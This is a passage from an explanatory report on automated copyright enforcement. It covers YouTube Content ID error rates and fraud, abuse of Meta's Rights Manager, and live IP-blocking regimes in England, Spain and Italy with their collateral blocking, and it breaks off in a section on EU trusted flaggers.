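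Many uploaders stop before that point. In the second half of 2023, the last period for which this report gives YouTube's stage-by-stage counts, claimants rejected about 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6 per cent of those rejections. Claimants rejected 81,833 appeals. In 84 per cent of those cases, the uploader then cancelled the appeal or deleted the video, which uploaders can do when the claimant requests removal in seven days instead of immediately.

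### What the dispute figures measure

TorrentFreak's report gives YouTube's totals for the whole of 2025:

- Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims, 14 per cent more than in 2024.
- Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51 per cent.
- Uploaders won 67.42 per cent of the disputes, and 75 per cent of the appeals that followed.
- In 10,698 cases the argument got as far as a counter-notice, and fewer than 1 per cent of those led to a lawsuit, so at most about a hundred of the year's claims reached a court this way.

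Uploaders dispute and win about 0.35 per cent of claims, but the share of claims that are wrong is probably higher, because uploaders have plenty of reasons to leave a wrong claim alone. YouTube emails them about claims, but somebody who posted a video ten years ago may not read the email. If the claimant is only running advertisements, an uploader who was earning nothing from the video loses no income. Uploaders with more to lose may be afraid to dispute a claim, since YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* warns that a dispute "without a valid reason" can end in removal and a strike.

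Interviews and surveys of creators are consistent with this, as are the 135 complaint videos analysed in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024). The creators complained of slow appeals and risks to their privacy, and described editing or deleting claimed videos instead of fighting the claims. They criticised abuse of manual reporting tools nearly twice as often as automated claims, which suggests that each automated claim does less damage. The sample includes only people angry enough to make a video, so it can't show how common wrong claims are.

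The 67 per cent success rate would overstate the share of errors among all claims, because uploaders with good cases are more likely to dispute. Uploaders can also win because the claimant did not reply. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 disputed claims in which the rights holder released 8 and let the other 21 lapse. Some of those 21 claims may have been valid.

The estimated share of claims that are wrong depends heavily on what share of wrong claims uploaders dispute, which nobody knows. Suppose all 8.7 million disputes that uploaders won in 2025 concerned wrong claims. If uploaders disputed half of the wrong claims, there were about 17 million of them, or 0.7 per cent of all claims. If they disputed one in twenty, there were about 173 million, or 7 per cent.

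### An audit with known answers

A better method is to upload material whose copyright status is known. Arnórsson and colleagues did this with music, in a study that is still a preliminary draft. One of their samples consisted of classical pieces long out of copyright, in recordings under licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID, so any claim on them was a mistake.

Nearly half of the uploads that should have been free of copyright claims received one. The software was generally good at identifying the music, and the errors often came from incomplete or unverified ownership information. YouTube does not ask rights holders for copyright expiry dates, so a claim can remain after the copyright expires unless the owner withdraws it or an uploader objects.

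This doesn't mean that half of all claims are wrong, because most people who put music on YouTube probably use songs that are still in copyright. If one music upload in twenty contained nothing to claim, and the system flagged half of those and 90 per cent of the rest, about 3 per cent of its claims would be wrong. That share of all 2025's claims is about 70 million, more than five times the number that uploaders disputed. The one in twenty is invented, and classical music is a hard case because many recordings of the same piece sound alike, but the example shows that many claims could be wrong even if uploaders dispute few of them.

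The audit also found under-enforcement. The system flagged about 90 per cent of the copyrighted works from major labels but about half of those from other labels.

### The MediaMuv fraud

Webster Batista and Jose Teran set up a company called MediaMuv and falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 songs on YouTube. The scheme brought them about $23.4 million. Teran pleaded guilty and received a 70-month prison sentence in June 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023). Batista later received 46 months.

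MediaMuv was not a member of Content ID, so the two men got access through a trusted company that was (TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*). They used forged documents, among other means, to present themselves to that company and to YouTube as the owners, and they collected money for almost four years (TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam*).

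The dispute process was badly suited to catching the fraud, because an uploader who objected would have been asking the fraudsters, or the company acting for them, to review their own claim. The musicians were not party to those disputes and had to notice for themselves that somebody else was collecting their royalties. Hundreds of artists eventually came forward, and the court ordered $3.3 million in restitution, about a seventh of what the men had taken.

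### Backdated posts in Meta's Rights Manager

Meta has a similar tool for Facebook and Instagram, called Rights Manager. Meta's *Intellectual Property* page says participating rights holders upload reference files and decide whether to block a matching video, claim its advertising income, monitor it or report it. In 2026 several Indian creators told the Delhi High Court that scammers were using the tool against the people who made the videos.

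Pushkar Raj Thakur, a financial educator, and Neeraj Joshi, another creator, described the method in their lawsuits. Bar and Bench's *Facebook's edit function misused to backdate posts and claim copyright*, from an Indian legal news site, sets out the steps they allege:

1. The scammer has an old Facebook post containing some unrelated photograph or video.
2. When a creator publishes a new video on Instagram, the scammer downloads it and uses Facebook's edit function to put it into the old post.
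3. The post keeps its old date, so the copy appears to be older than the original.
4. The scammer claims the video in Rights Manager and files copyright strikes against the creator.

Thakur says that he lost access to dozens of videos this way, and that Meta refused to let him use Rights Manager while the scammers kept using it. The creators blame an automated system, which they say did not properly check authorship or edit history. Meta says that trained staff review reports, partly to guard against fraudulent ones. But a human reviewer who relied on the dates might not have helped much.

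No court has yet ruled on whether the scammers worked in this way, but Meta has conceded that some of the strikes were false. It told the court that it had reversed fraudulent strikes against Mohit Kumar, a business coach. It also found that 13 strikes against Saurabh Maurya, who posts as "IITian Trader", were fake, and restored his account. In September, several other creators complained to SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, that scammers were demanding money to stop the strikes, according to the group's *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026).

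Kumar's lawyer said that Meta had rejected Kumar's three applications for Rights Manager without a clear reason, while people with a few hundred followers seemed to have been given access. Bar and Bench's *Why are scammers getting Meta’s copyright protection tool but not creators?* reports that Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani compared this to "giving the key to the robber" and asked Meta to produce its criteria.

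In Maurya's case, the judge also agreed to consider whether platforms may suspend accounts because of copyright strikes. Maurya's lawyer proposed that only registered copyright owners, or people whom a court has declared to be owners, should be able to request a strike (Bar and Bench, *Can social media platforms suspend accounts based on copyright strikes?*). This would make it much harder for impostors to request strikes, but it would also shut out the many creators who have never registered anything, perhaps including some of those now suing.

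### The case for rationing access

YouTube's main defence is the number of claims. Spending one minute on each claim made in 2025 would take about 21,000 full-time staff, and a minute is not long enough to judge ownership or fair use. YouTube does have people who monitor reference files. When they or their software find a suspicious file, they ask the rights holder to review it, and if nobody answers, they delete the file and release all its claims.

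YouTube also argues that it has to restrict access to a tool as powerful as Content ID. Anyone can use its ordinary removal form, and in 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6 per cent of the requests made through it to be likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools. Content ID is available only to companies that own exclusive rights to a lot of material that people frequently upload, and YouTube reviews whether they still need it. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID, while 295,531 filed removal requests through the ordinary form.

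This is a good argument against opening Content ID to everyone. It is weaker evidence about how accurate the approved users are, because YouTube's figure for abuse covers only deliberate misuse that its staff detected. An approved label that mistakenly claims a piece whose copyright has expired has not committed abuse by YouTube's definitions.

Rights holders argue in their defence that they rarely want anything removed. They chose to earn money from more than 90 per cent of claims in 2025, and YouTube had paid them over $12 billion through Content ID by the end of 2024. This is close to Wu's tolerated use, except that the owner now gets paid. Viewers can still watch the video, and an uploader who would otherwise have faced a takedown keeps an audience. For most fan videos with a hit song in the background, this is probably better for everyone than section 512.

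But it also means that a claimant can collect advertising money from a wrong claim until somebody objects. In the model with invented numbers, an ordinary claimant gained nothing from a mistaken removal. YouTube can withdraw access or close accounts, which is a serious threat to a record label but less of one to a company like MediaMuv, which had no legitimate catalogue to lose.

Because access is rationed, most of the checking happens when a company applies for it. A company with access can then act on millions of videos before anyone neutral reviews its claims. Companies without access can send notices one at a time or pay an intermediary for indirect access. Arnórsson and colleagues point out that some small labels may decide the fees aren't worth it, so the gap between major labels and the rest is not entirely due to exclusion.

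Somebody else had registered Kumar's videos, and he could not register them himself. Giving every creator access to Rights Manager would solve that problem but also let in more impostors. Thakur has instead asked the court for identity checks on the people who use Rights Manager and checks on the dates and edit history of what they register. These checks would cost money, but Meta would need to check each reference file only once, however many videos it later matched.

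## Blocking orders that rights holders update during live sport

Takedown notices and matching tools depend on the host's cooperation. Pirate streaming services often choose hosts that ignore complaints, so sports leagues have turned to the internet providers that connect viewers to the streams. Courts and regulators in several European countries now order these providers to block access. Because pirates change addresses often, a fixed list of blocked addresses soon goes out of date. A dynamic blocking order lets someone, usually the rights holder, add to the list without a new ruling.

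*The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026) describes an even faster version called live blocking. The rights holder's staff look for pirate streams during a match, and providers must block each new one within minutes. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out the study at the request and with the support of Nord Security, the company behind NordVPN. A VPN can get around national blocks by sending a user's traffic through a server in another country, and some authorities now want VPN companies to apply the blocks too. The study's account of the technology is standard, but its policy conclusions favor Nord Security's interests.

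### Why one address can serve thousands of sites

When someone types a domain name into a browser, the browser asks a server called a resolver for the matching IP address, then sends its request to that numerical address.

Internet providers can block a site when a viewer's device looks up its domain name or when the device connects to its IP address. With domain blocking, the provider's resolver doesn't return the site's address, or returns the address of a warning page. This affects only the names on the list, but a viewer can get around it in seconds by switching to another resolver. With IP blocking, the provider drops all traffic to and from the address. Switching resolvers doesn't get around this, but the block also cuts off everything else at that address.

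Many websites may share a single IP address. Hosting companies put many small websites on one machine. Content delivery networks, such as Cloudflare, answer visitors on behalf of a huge number of websites from a shared pool of addresses, and tell the sites apart by the name in each request. A provider that blocks an address stops the request before the network can read that name. Cloudflare's Alissa Starzak said in TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain* that a single address can have hundreds of thousands or even millions of domains behind it.

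The customer using an address also changes when content delivery networks move customers between addresses or hosting companies give a departing customer's address to the next one. Collateral blocking is the loss of access to unrelated services because they share an address with a blocked one.

### FAPL v BT

In March 2017 the Football Association Premier League (FAPL), which runs the top division of English football, asked the High Court to make BT and other internet providers block pirate streaming servers. The league relied on its copyright in the recorded camera feed and the on-screen logos and graphics. Mr Justice Arnold granted the order in *FAPL v BT*. According to *Copyright*, a note on the case by the law firm Bird & Bird, the court thought blocking servers would work better than blocking the websites that linked to them, because many websites typically used the same server.

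FAPL supplied the list of servers and could update it every week. The IPKat (2017), a blog on intellectual property law, set out the limits on this power:

- The blocks applied only while broadcasters were showing live Premier League footage.
- The list started afresh each match week.
- Each week, the hosting company received a notice if one of its addresses was on the list.
- The order ran from 18 March to 22 May 2017, when the season ended.

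FAPL could also add a server only if it did not "know or have reason to believe", in the wording that Commsrisk reprints, that the server had any other substantial purpose. An address that Cloudflare shares among thousands of customers would fail this test, since FAPL could hardly claim not to know that Cloudflare shares addresses.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *High Court orders ISPs to block their customers*, a hosting company could apply to the court after receiving a weekly notice, which gave someone outside the case a chance to object. The order also lasted only a short time, so FAPL had to apply for another, and the judge could then review how the blocking had gone. He granted a second order in July 2017 for the next season and a third in July 2018.

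These safeguards depended heavily on FAPL's good behaviour, because the league decided whether a server met the condition. WILMap's *FAPL v BT & others* (2017), an entry in a Stanford database of court cases, notes that the parties had largely agreed the order between them. Two of the providers, BT and Sky, were also paying to broadcast the league's matches, so they too stood to gain from blocking pirate streams. By 2018 Arnold was deciding an application of this kind on paper, without the providers being represented.

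Outsiders cannot easily check the results either. *UK/HC-2017-000458*, a page on 451 Unavailable, a site that tracks court-ordered blocking, records that nobody has made the addresses public. The English order's written terms look careful, but there seem to be no measurements of its side effects to compare with those from Spain and Italy.

### LaLiga's orders in Spain

Spain's football league, LaLiga, obtained its blocking order together with Telefónica, which broadcasts its matches and is one of the country's largest internet providers. According to Coinerella's critical blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad*, the ruling lists 123 IP addresses and allows the applicants to add "successor" addresses at their own discretion. LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, has reportedly said that up to 3,000 addresses are now blocked and that 35 to 45 per cent of them belong to Cloudflare. That total would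 be about 24 times the number listed in the ruling.

The best measurements come from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit that monitors internet censorship. Its *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* combined connection tests from inside Spain with scans showing which IP addresses 9.2 million popular domains used. In its announcement, OONI (2026) reported that at least 554,510 of the domains, about one in seventeen, were blocked at some point during match broadcasts over six months. During most broadcasts, blocking 4 to 20 addresses within an hour affected more than 400,000 domains.

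The Next Web's *Spain's LALIGA piracy blocks knocked out 500,000+ innocent websites* (2026) reports that 501,305 of the affected domains were on 2,218 blocked Cloudflare addresses, or about 226 domains per address. Another 18,592 were on a single address at the website builder Squarespace. The affected organisations included Amnesty International and the climate research group Berkeley Earth. The outages began at kick-off and stopped at the end of the match.

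The headline slightly overstates the evidence. OONI counted every domain behind a blocked address, so the total presumably includes some pirate sites and abandoned pages. Its researchers said only that the affected domains include legitimate ones. But piracy can't plausibly explain 400,000 popular domains behind a few addresses.

OONI also found that one provider, Digi, went beyond blocking and presented users with false security certificates in place of the real ones for 10,759 domains. This technique can let a network operator read traffic between a user and a website.

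The blocks can last much longer than a match for the people they affect. Olivier Maras, a consultant in the province of Alicante, had spent 115 hours without access to his business by 22 October 2026, according to *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026).

It isn't clear whom he could complain to. In June, Bustos reported in *Tebas tiene coartada para seguir bloqueando internet durante el Mundial* (2026) that the Spanish Congress wanted to prohibit the blocks, which LaLiga was continuing through the promotion play-offs. In September, Bustos accused the government and the judiciary of refusing responsibility for the harm to third parties in *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos* (2026). Pastor reported in *Los bloqueos de IP de LaLiga amenazan la próxima temporada* (2025) that Cloudflare had gone to the Constitutional Court in June 2025. The blocks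 returned with the new season anyway, and Euronews' *Cuando hay fútbol en España deja de funcionar medio internet* (2026) noted that LaLiga still had judicial backing.

#### The Proton list

In December 2026, a complaint to the European Commission about how LaLiga builds its blocklists became public. The Swiss VPN provider Proton said in it that LaLiga had sent it a list of 217,081 entries at 20:46 on 17 October. Proton was supposed to have the blocks in place by 21:00, when Valencia were due to kick off against Athletic Club. El Folio's *Proton denuncia 217.000 entradas de LaLiga, incluido su logo* (2026) reports that the entries pointed to 5,357 different domains and IP addresses. By Proton's account, they included images of the Spanish and German flags, pages on the software site GitHub, and LaLiga's own logo on Wikimedia Commons.

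LaLiga denies having sent 217,000 unreviewed entries. It says the courts have authorised all its actions, the rulings set no maximum number of entries, and Proton keeps avoiding compliance. El Folio adds that a list of requests does not show that anyone blocked all the entries or that LaLiga failed to check them.

Both sides have an interest here, and Proton chose its examples to embarrass LaLiga. But even if LaLiga had reviewed every entry beforehand, Proton could not have, because it would have had to check more than 380 domains and addresses a minute to finish before kick-off. This matters more than the logo because the ruling lets the applicants decide what to add to the list, and the company receiving it is the only other party that could catch a mistake before it takes effect.

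### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy wrote a similar arrangement into law in July 2023, when its parliament unanimously passed Law 93/2023. Under the law, the communications regulator, AGCOM, operates a platform called Piracy Shield. SP Tech, a company associated with the law firm Studio Previti, donated the software. Cloudflare says Studio Previti represents Serie A, Italy's top football league.

The most detailed independent account of the system is by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, a 2025 study led from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. A block goes through these steps:

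1. A rights holder that AGCOM has authorised to use the platform finds a pirate stream. It submits a ticket listing domains, IP addresses or both, along with evidence.
2. The platform stores the evidence and makes the list available to internet providers. Nobody at AGCOM or at the providers assesses the claim first.
3. The providers must block everything on the list within 30 minutes.
4. The blocks stay in place until AGCOM lifts them.

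The rights holder decides what to block, though AGCOM looks like a neutral decider and the blocks carry its legal authority. The law reflects the rights holder's role by making it fully responsible for the accuracy of the ticket.

When the platform launched in early 2024, it had no procedure for removing a block. Within a month, a ticket included a Cloudflare address, and more than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy.

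Parliament amended the law in October 2024. Rights holders may now list an address if people use it "predominantly" for illegal activity, a term the law does not define. The English condition is stricter because it excludes any address that has another substantial purpose. The amendment also extended the blocking duty to VPN companies and resolver operators anywhere in the world.

It also created an objection procedure with a five-day limit. The owner of a blocked domain or address can ask AGCOM to lift the block, but must show that nothing illegal is happening there. Owners also have to know about the block first, and AGCOM does not publish the list and has reportedly refused several freedom of information requests for it. Since 2025 it has had a website where people can look up one domain or address at a time, which helps only those who already suspect a block.

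#### The Google Drive outage

At 18:56 on Saturday 19 October 2024, a rights holder submitted a ticket that listed a Google subdomain. Google Drive and YouTube relied on it and stopped working for users in Italy. AGCOM lifted the block several hours later, but some resolvers had stored the blocked result, so the effects continued into the next day.

This was a domain block, which is supposed to be the precise kind. It affected only the domain named on the ticket, but that was the wrong domain. A short check by someone with no stake in the match would probably have caught the error, because few people would mistake a Google address for a pirate service. The mistake took hours to fix, even though Google is well placed to get such mistakes corrected.

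### What the Twente researchers found

Sommese and colleagues wanted to measure the side effects of the blocking but had no official list to work from. They found a list on GitHub that somebody had been updating regularly. The page carried a notice that the data was random and not real.

They tested this by looking up the entries one by one. AGCOM's lookup site uses a puzzle to keep out automated queries, so they checked the first 7,624 IP addresses there by hand. Their results matched those from a similar site run by Infotech, an Italian internet provider, so they used Infotech's site to check the rest. The list was genuine and almost complete. Infotech was reporting 10,835 active IP address blocks at the time, and the researchers had confirmed 10,766.

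Between February 2024 and 4 June 2025, rights holders had blocked 10,918 IPv4 addresses, and AGCOM had lifted the block on only 152 of them. Of 42,654 blocked domains, 18,849 were still blocked. The researchers think AGCOM removed old domains to make room for new ones, because the platform could at first hold only 18,000, so the removals aren't evidence that it was correcting mistakes.

To find collateral blocking, they searched records of about 262 million domains and 1.8 billion names from website security certificates for anything that depended on a blocked address or domain. After excluding names that rights holders had blocked directly, they found 7,114 affected names, of which 6,712 were completely cut off and 402 were partly cut off.

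These figures are easy to misread as a count of innocent websites. Only 1,931 of the 7,114 names responded to a web request, and the researchers looked at each of those pages themselves:

| What the page showed | Number |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to streaming | 510 |
| Related to streaming | 617 |
| Impossible to tell (parked domain, access denied and so on) | 804 |

The researchers confirmed 510 sites as collateral damage on one date. This is a minimum, because they could not see every site on the internet and checked only web pages. The sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant, a nunnery and a telehealth programme for missionaries. Blocks on only 131 IP addresses caused 508 of the 510 cases.

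The researchers also found 665 unrelated sites that past blocks had affected. A Portuguese hosting provider noticed that it had lost email contact with its Italian customers and asked its supplier for a new IP address, without ever learning that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one. Its customers had suffered disruption for 16 days. Domains were affected for about 320 days on average. Owners who knew about the objection procedure would presumably have used it sooner.

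Permanent blocks also affect people who had no connection to the original stream. The study found 453 addresses that were leased to new users only after being blocked. AGCOM had unblocked two of them, so the other 451 didn't work in Italy, and their new users quite possibly didn't know why. One rights holder blocked an address that Telecom Italia was using to display its notice that a site had been blocked.

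Antonio Prado, one of the authors, has been chief technical officer at several Italian internet providers, which have to pay for the blocking themselves. He and his co-authors chose not to publish their verified list, which makes their work harder to repeat. Neither point casts much doubt on the main figures, because they checked each address against lookup sites that anyone can use.

#### Whether the pirates moved

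The evidence about pirates is weaker. Of the 6,630 blocked domains with address records, 5,259 started using at least one new address after the block, and 4,039 pointed to at least one address that was not on the list. In addition, 1,568 domains began using IPv6, a newer type of address that Piracy Shield can block but apparently never had.

Much of this is probably evasion, but ordinary websites also change addresses. The researchers did not compare the blocked domains with similar unblocked ones, so the share that moved because of the block is unknown. Viewers using their provider's own resolver would still find a domain blocked after it changed address.

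Rights holders have kept submitting tickets, and by October 2026 they had blocked more than 121,000 domains and 20,000 IP addresses since the law took effect, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). That is nearly three times as many domains and almost twice as many addresses as the Twente researchers counted 16 months earlier. Prado argues in *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* that the continual movement of domains is a reason to pursue the operators, since nearly 77 per cent of the blocked addresses were in the European Union, where Italian rights holders should find it easier to sue.

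### Cloudflare's fine

Cloudflare refused to register with Piracy Shield and challenged it in the Italian courts. On 29 December 2025 AGCOM fined the company €14 million. Nemeroff and Terrell, who give Cloudflare's side in *Standing up for the open Internet*, say that the law caps such fines at 2 per cent of revenue in the relevant jurisdiction, or about €140,000 on the company's Italian earnings, and that AGCOM used its worldwide revenue instead.

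Six days before the fine, an administrative court ordered AGCOM to give Cloudflare the records behind the blocking orders. Nemeroff and Terrell say that AGCOM then offered to let Cloudflare inspect some of the records under supervision at AGCOM's premises in Naples. They also cite a June 2025 letter in which the European Commission criticised the system's lack of oversight.

Cloudflare appealed against the fine on 8 March 2026. On 17 July the regional administrative court of Lazio, in Rome, rejected its challenges to both the fine and Piracy Shield itself, as Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* reported the next day. Cloudflare said it would appeal again. Lega Serie B, which runs the second division, welcomed the decision, according to Cundò's *Piracy Shield, il TAR Lazio conferma la legittimità del sistema* (2026).

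Everyeye's *Non è vero che non sbaglia* reports that Elisa Giomi was the only AGCOM commissioner to vote against the fine. After the major outages, she had called on AGCOM to suspend the platform.

The fine makes refusing a ticket very expensive, and a provider has half an hour to decide. Its incentives are much like those of a US host deciding whether to reject a doubtful copyright notice. Unlike the host, though, the provider cannot pass on an objection from the site's owner, because the owner usually isn't its customer and doesn't know about the ticket.

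### The case for speed

AGCOM and the leagues justify the short deadline on the grounds that hardly anyone pays for a football match once they know the score. A film, by contrast, still has most of its sales ahead of it if a pirated copy comes down a week late. If a judge had to approve each new address, the approval would come after the match ended, too late to protect the broadcast. Marcus and colleagues, who oppose most of this blocking, acknowledge that even a brief block might matter for sport and that a delayed one could be irrelevant.

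Sommese and colleagues cite a LaLiga estimate that illegal streaming causes losses of about €200 million a year. Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, reports that the league now says up to €700 million. These figures may count different things, and both come from LaLiga, the claimant.

It is also unclear how much of the loss blocking recovers. Marcus and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Brett Danaher and others, who found that legal viewing rose by 3 to 8 per cent after waves of website blocking in India and Brazil. An earlier Dutch study found that blocking The Pirate Bay had no effect on the share of people using it. Neither study covered live football, so they do not show whether fans who lose a stream during a match most often buy a subscription, find another stream or go to a bar.

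In the threshold model, greater harm from leaving a violation up justifies acting on weaker evidence. If the leagues are right about all of this, that justifies blocking an address at kick-off before checking it and keeping the block until the match ends, but not keeping it blocked afterwards or leaving its owner uninformed. Urgency is also a poor argument for films and television series, yet AGCOM extended Piracy Shield to some of these in March 2025.

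As a compromise, France had rights holders report pirate streams to the audiovisual regulator, ARCOM, which verified them before internet providers blocked them. Each block lasted for a set time. Sommese and colleagues think these time limits are probably why there were few complaints of collateral blocking. They report that France has since passed a bill allowing immediate blocking, so the leagues evidently found the system too slow.

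### Which safeguards made the difference

Rights holders choose the targets under all three systems, which differ in what rights holders may add, how long a block lasts and who can object.

| | England, FAPL v BT | Spain, LaLiga | Italy, Piracy Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the blocking | A judge, for one season at a time | A court, in a ruling that lists 123 addresses | Parliament, with AGCOM running the platform |
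| Which addresses the rights holder may add | Servers with no other known substantial purpose | "Successor" addresses, at its own discretion | Addresses with "predominantly" illegal use |
| How long a block lasts | Live matches only, with a new list each week | Usually the length of the match | Until AGCOM lifts it |
| How an affected party can object | The host receives a weekly notice and can go to court | Through the courts | The owner asks AGCOM, under a five-day limit |

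The condition on shared servers probably matters most. LaLiga already confines most of its blocks to match times, so a new leaseholder of an address avoids the permanent damage found in Italy. But it also blocks addresses that belong to Cloudflare, which takes hundreds of thousands of domains offline every weekend. A rule that excluded addresses with another substantial use would prevent most of this. LaLiga would reply that pirates would then all move behind Cloudflare, and it may well be right. The courts would have to decide whether a league's broadcasting income justifies that much disruption to everyone else, a decision the league has largely made itself so far.

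The weekly reset limits how long an address stays blocked. If Piracy Shield's list had emptied every Monday, most of the 451 leased addresses would have been usable within days without anyone having to file an objection. Rights holders would have to find persistent pirate servers again each week, but they have to watch the streams anyway.

Notifying the hosting company takes little effort and would also help the rights holder. A host that learns a customer is streaming Serie A can close the account, which stops the stream in every country. Publishing the blocklist after the match would let outsiders check it for errors, but it would also show pirates which addresses the leagues had found.

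Marcus and colleagues go further, recommending that authorities avoid IP blocking, review blocking orders before or soon after they take effect, and make rights holders share the costs and pay for the damage their mistakes cause. These proposals would benefit Nord Security, but they would also fix the problem that rights holders benefit from broad blocks while strangers are harmed. Italian law already makes rights holders responsible for their tickets. To use that rule, the mechanic or the nunnery would have to discover the block, find out who submitted the ticket, and prove a loss, but AGCOM keeps the list and the claimants' names secret.

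## Trusted flaggers under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, anyone can report content to the platform that hosts it. National regulators accredit some organisations as trusted flaggers, whose notices platforms must handle first. The platform still decides whether the content is illegal and whether to remove it, so claimants have much less power than Italian rights holders, who can make internet providers block an address before anyone else has reviewed the claim. The platform's decision is a weak check, however, unless it really examines trusted flaggers' notices.

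### An ordinary notice

Article 16 covers every hosting service, however small. A host must offer an easy electronic way to report content, and its form must let the sender supply four things:

- an explanation of why the content is illegal;
- its exact location, usually a web address;
- the sender's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

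"Illegal" means against EU law or the law of a member state, so a notice can concern hate speech, a pirated film or a toy that breaks safety rules. The host must confirm receipt of the notice, decide on it diligently and objectively, and tell the sender the result.

Hosts in the EU are generally not liable for illegal content they don't know about. A notice counts as giving them that knowledge only if a diligent host could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. An EU host can therefore leave doubtful content up with less risk than a US host that receives a copyright notice.

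Platforms have not always made reporting easy. Meta has had to promise more accessible reporting tools on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*.

### What the uploader learns

Under Article 17, a host that removes or demotes content, stops payments for it or suspends an account must normally send the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the law or platform rule that the content broke, any use of automated tools, and how to object, including through the platform's own complaints system and outside dispute bodies. Online platforms, except small ones, also send their statements to a public database run by the Commission.

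The statement must mention any notice that led to the decision, but it names the sender only where strictly necessary. EDPB (2026) reports on a consultation about the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Some respondents welcomed the Board's view that platforms should not have to identify people who report illegal content unless strictly necessary, because this protects those who report.

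The European rule better protects someone reporting a violent ex-partner, but it also makes it harder for a shop owner to find out that a competitor made all the complaints about the shop's page. US copyright law does roughly the opposite, since an uploader who objects must be identified to the claimant.

### Priority for accredited organisations

Article 22 requires online platforms to give priority to trusted flaggers' notices and to decide on them "without undue delay". It sets no fixed deadline, unlike Piracy Shield, which allows 30 minutes. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt.

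An organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator of its own country, the regulator responsible for the DSA there. The coordinator must be satisfied on three points:

- The organisation has particular expertise in finding and reporting illegal content.
- It is independent of online platforms.
- It prepares its notices diligently, accurately and objectively.

The status then applies to covered platforms throughout the EU, but only for notices in the organisation's area of expertise. The flagger must publish a report at least annually on its notices and what platforms did with them. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that these notices deserve priority because they should be more accurate than those of an average user. It also states that platforms have "the sole responsibility" for deciding on them.

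### Sanctions for unfounded notices

A platform that receives a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices from a flagger must send the evidence to the coordinator that accredited the flagger. If the coordinator finds good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation. The coordinator must give the flagger a chance to respond before revoking the status, as BIPT, the Belgian coordinator, explains to applicants.

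Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must consider how many unfounded notices the sender submitted, what share of the total they made up, how serious the abuse was and, if possible, what the sender intended. The article also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

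Suspending a sender is easier than enforcing the US penalty for false copyright notices, because nobody has to go to court or prove that the sender knew the claim was false. But suspension doesn't compensate the uploader, and it applies only to senders who frequently submit false notices, so a single one doesn't trigger it, however much damage it does. A suspended sender may also return under another name.

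### Flaggers with a stake in the outcome

*EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states on 6 November 2026. They include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, such as the financial supervisors of Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal, which report scams. None is a law enforcement body or an EU agency.

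Copyright holders can qualify as trusted flaggers because Article 22 requires independence from platforms but doesn't require flaggers to be neutral in the dispute. A film industry group can be a trusted flagger even if it wants a video taken down for commercial reasons, provided that its notices are accurate and objective. The DSA's preamble encourages industry associations to apply. Of the first 70 organisations on the European Commission's list in April 2026, 23 had intellectual property among their areas of expertise.

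One trusted flagger is SP Tech, which donated the software for Piracy Shield to AGCOM, Italy's Digital Services Coordinator. AGCOM accredited the company in July 2025 to flag intellectual property violations, scams and privacy violations, and would also have to investigate complaints about its notices. There is no evidence that SP Tech's notices are inaccurate. The law requires trusted flaggers to be independent only of the platforms, and SP Tech presumably is.

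The case for admitting interested flaggers is that they know their subject. A record company's agent can recognise its client's recordings, and a bank association learns of fraudulent investment adverts early because its members' customers lose money to them. Flaggers also don't decide what is taken down, so their bias should matter less than that of a claimant whose notice takes effect automatically.

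It is harder to say whether coordinators should look more closely at commercial applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, seem to favour this. BVDW (2026), a reply from the German digital industry's association, objects to two paragraphs that it reads as adding criteria for private applicants, because Article 22 does not distinguish between commercial and non-profit organisations. That reading of the article is right, but a coordinator still has to judge objectivity. It could reasonably ask whether a firm earns a fee for each item removed, a question that doesn't arise for a children's charity.

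BVDW itself suggests recognising commercial applicants only if their notices are of good quality, to limit automated or error-prone mass reporting. This seems a better test than the applicant's legal form, though it is hard to apply to a new applicant with no record of sending notices.

Trusted flaggers vary even in their independence from platforms. One had to show its coordinator that it received little or no platform funding, while others list platforms among their funders. Under the draft guidelines, as Euroconsumers (2026) quotes them, such support is "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence. Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations that work with companies, would like coordinators to ask about funding only when they have concrete grounds for concern. However, a coordinator might never discover those grounds without asking about funding.

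### What flaggers say about the work

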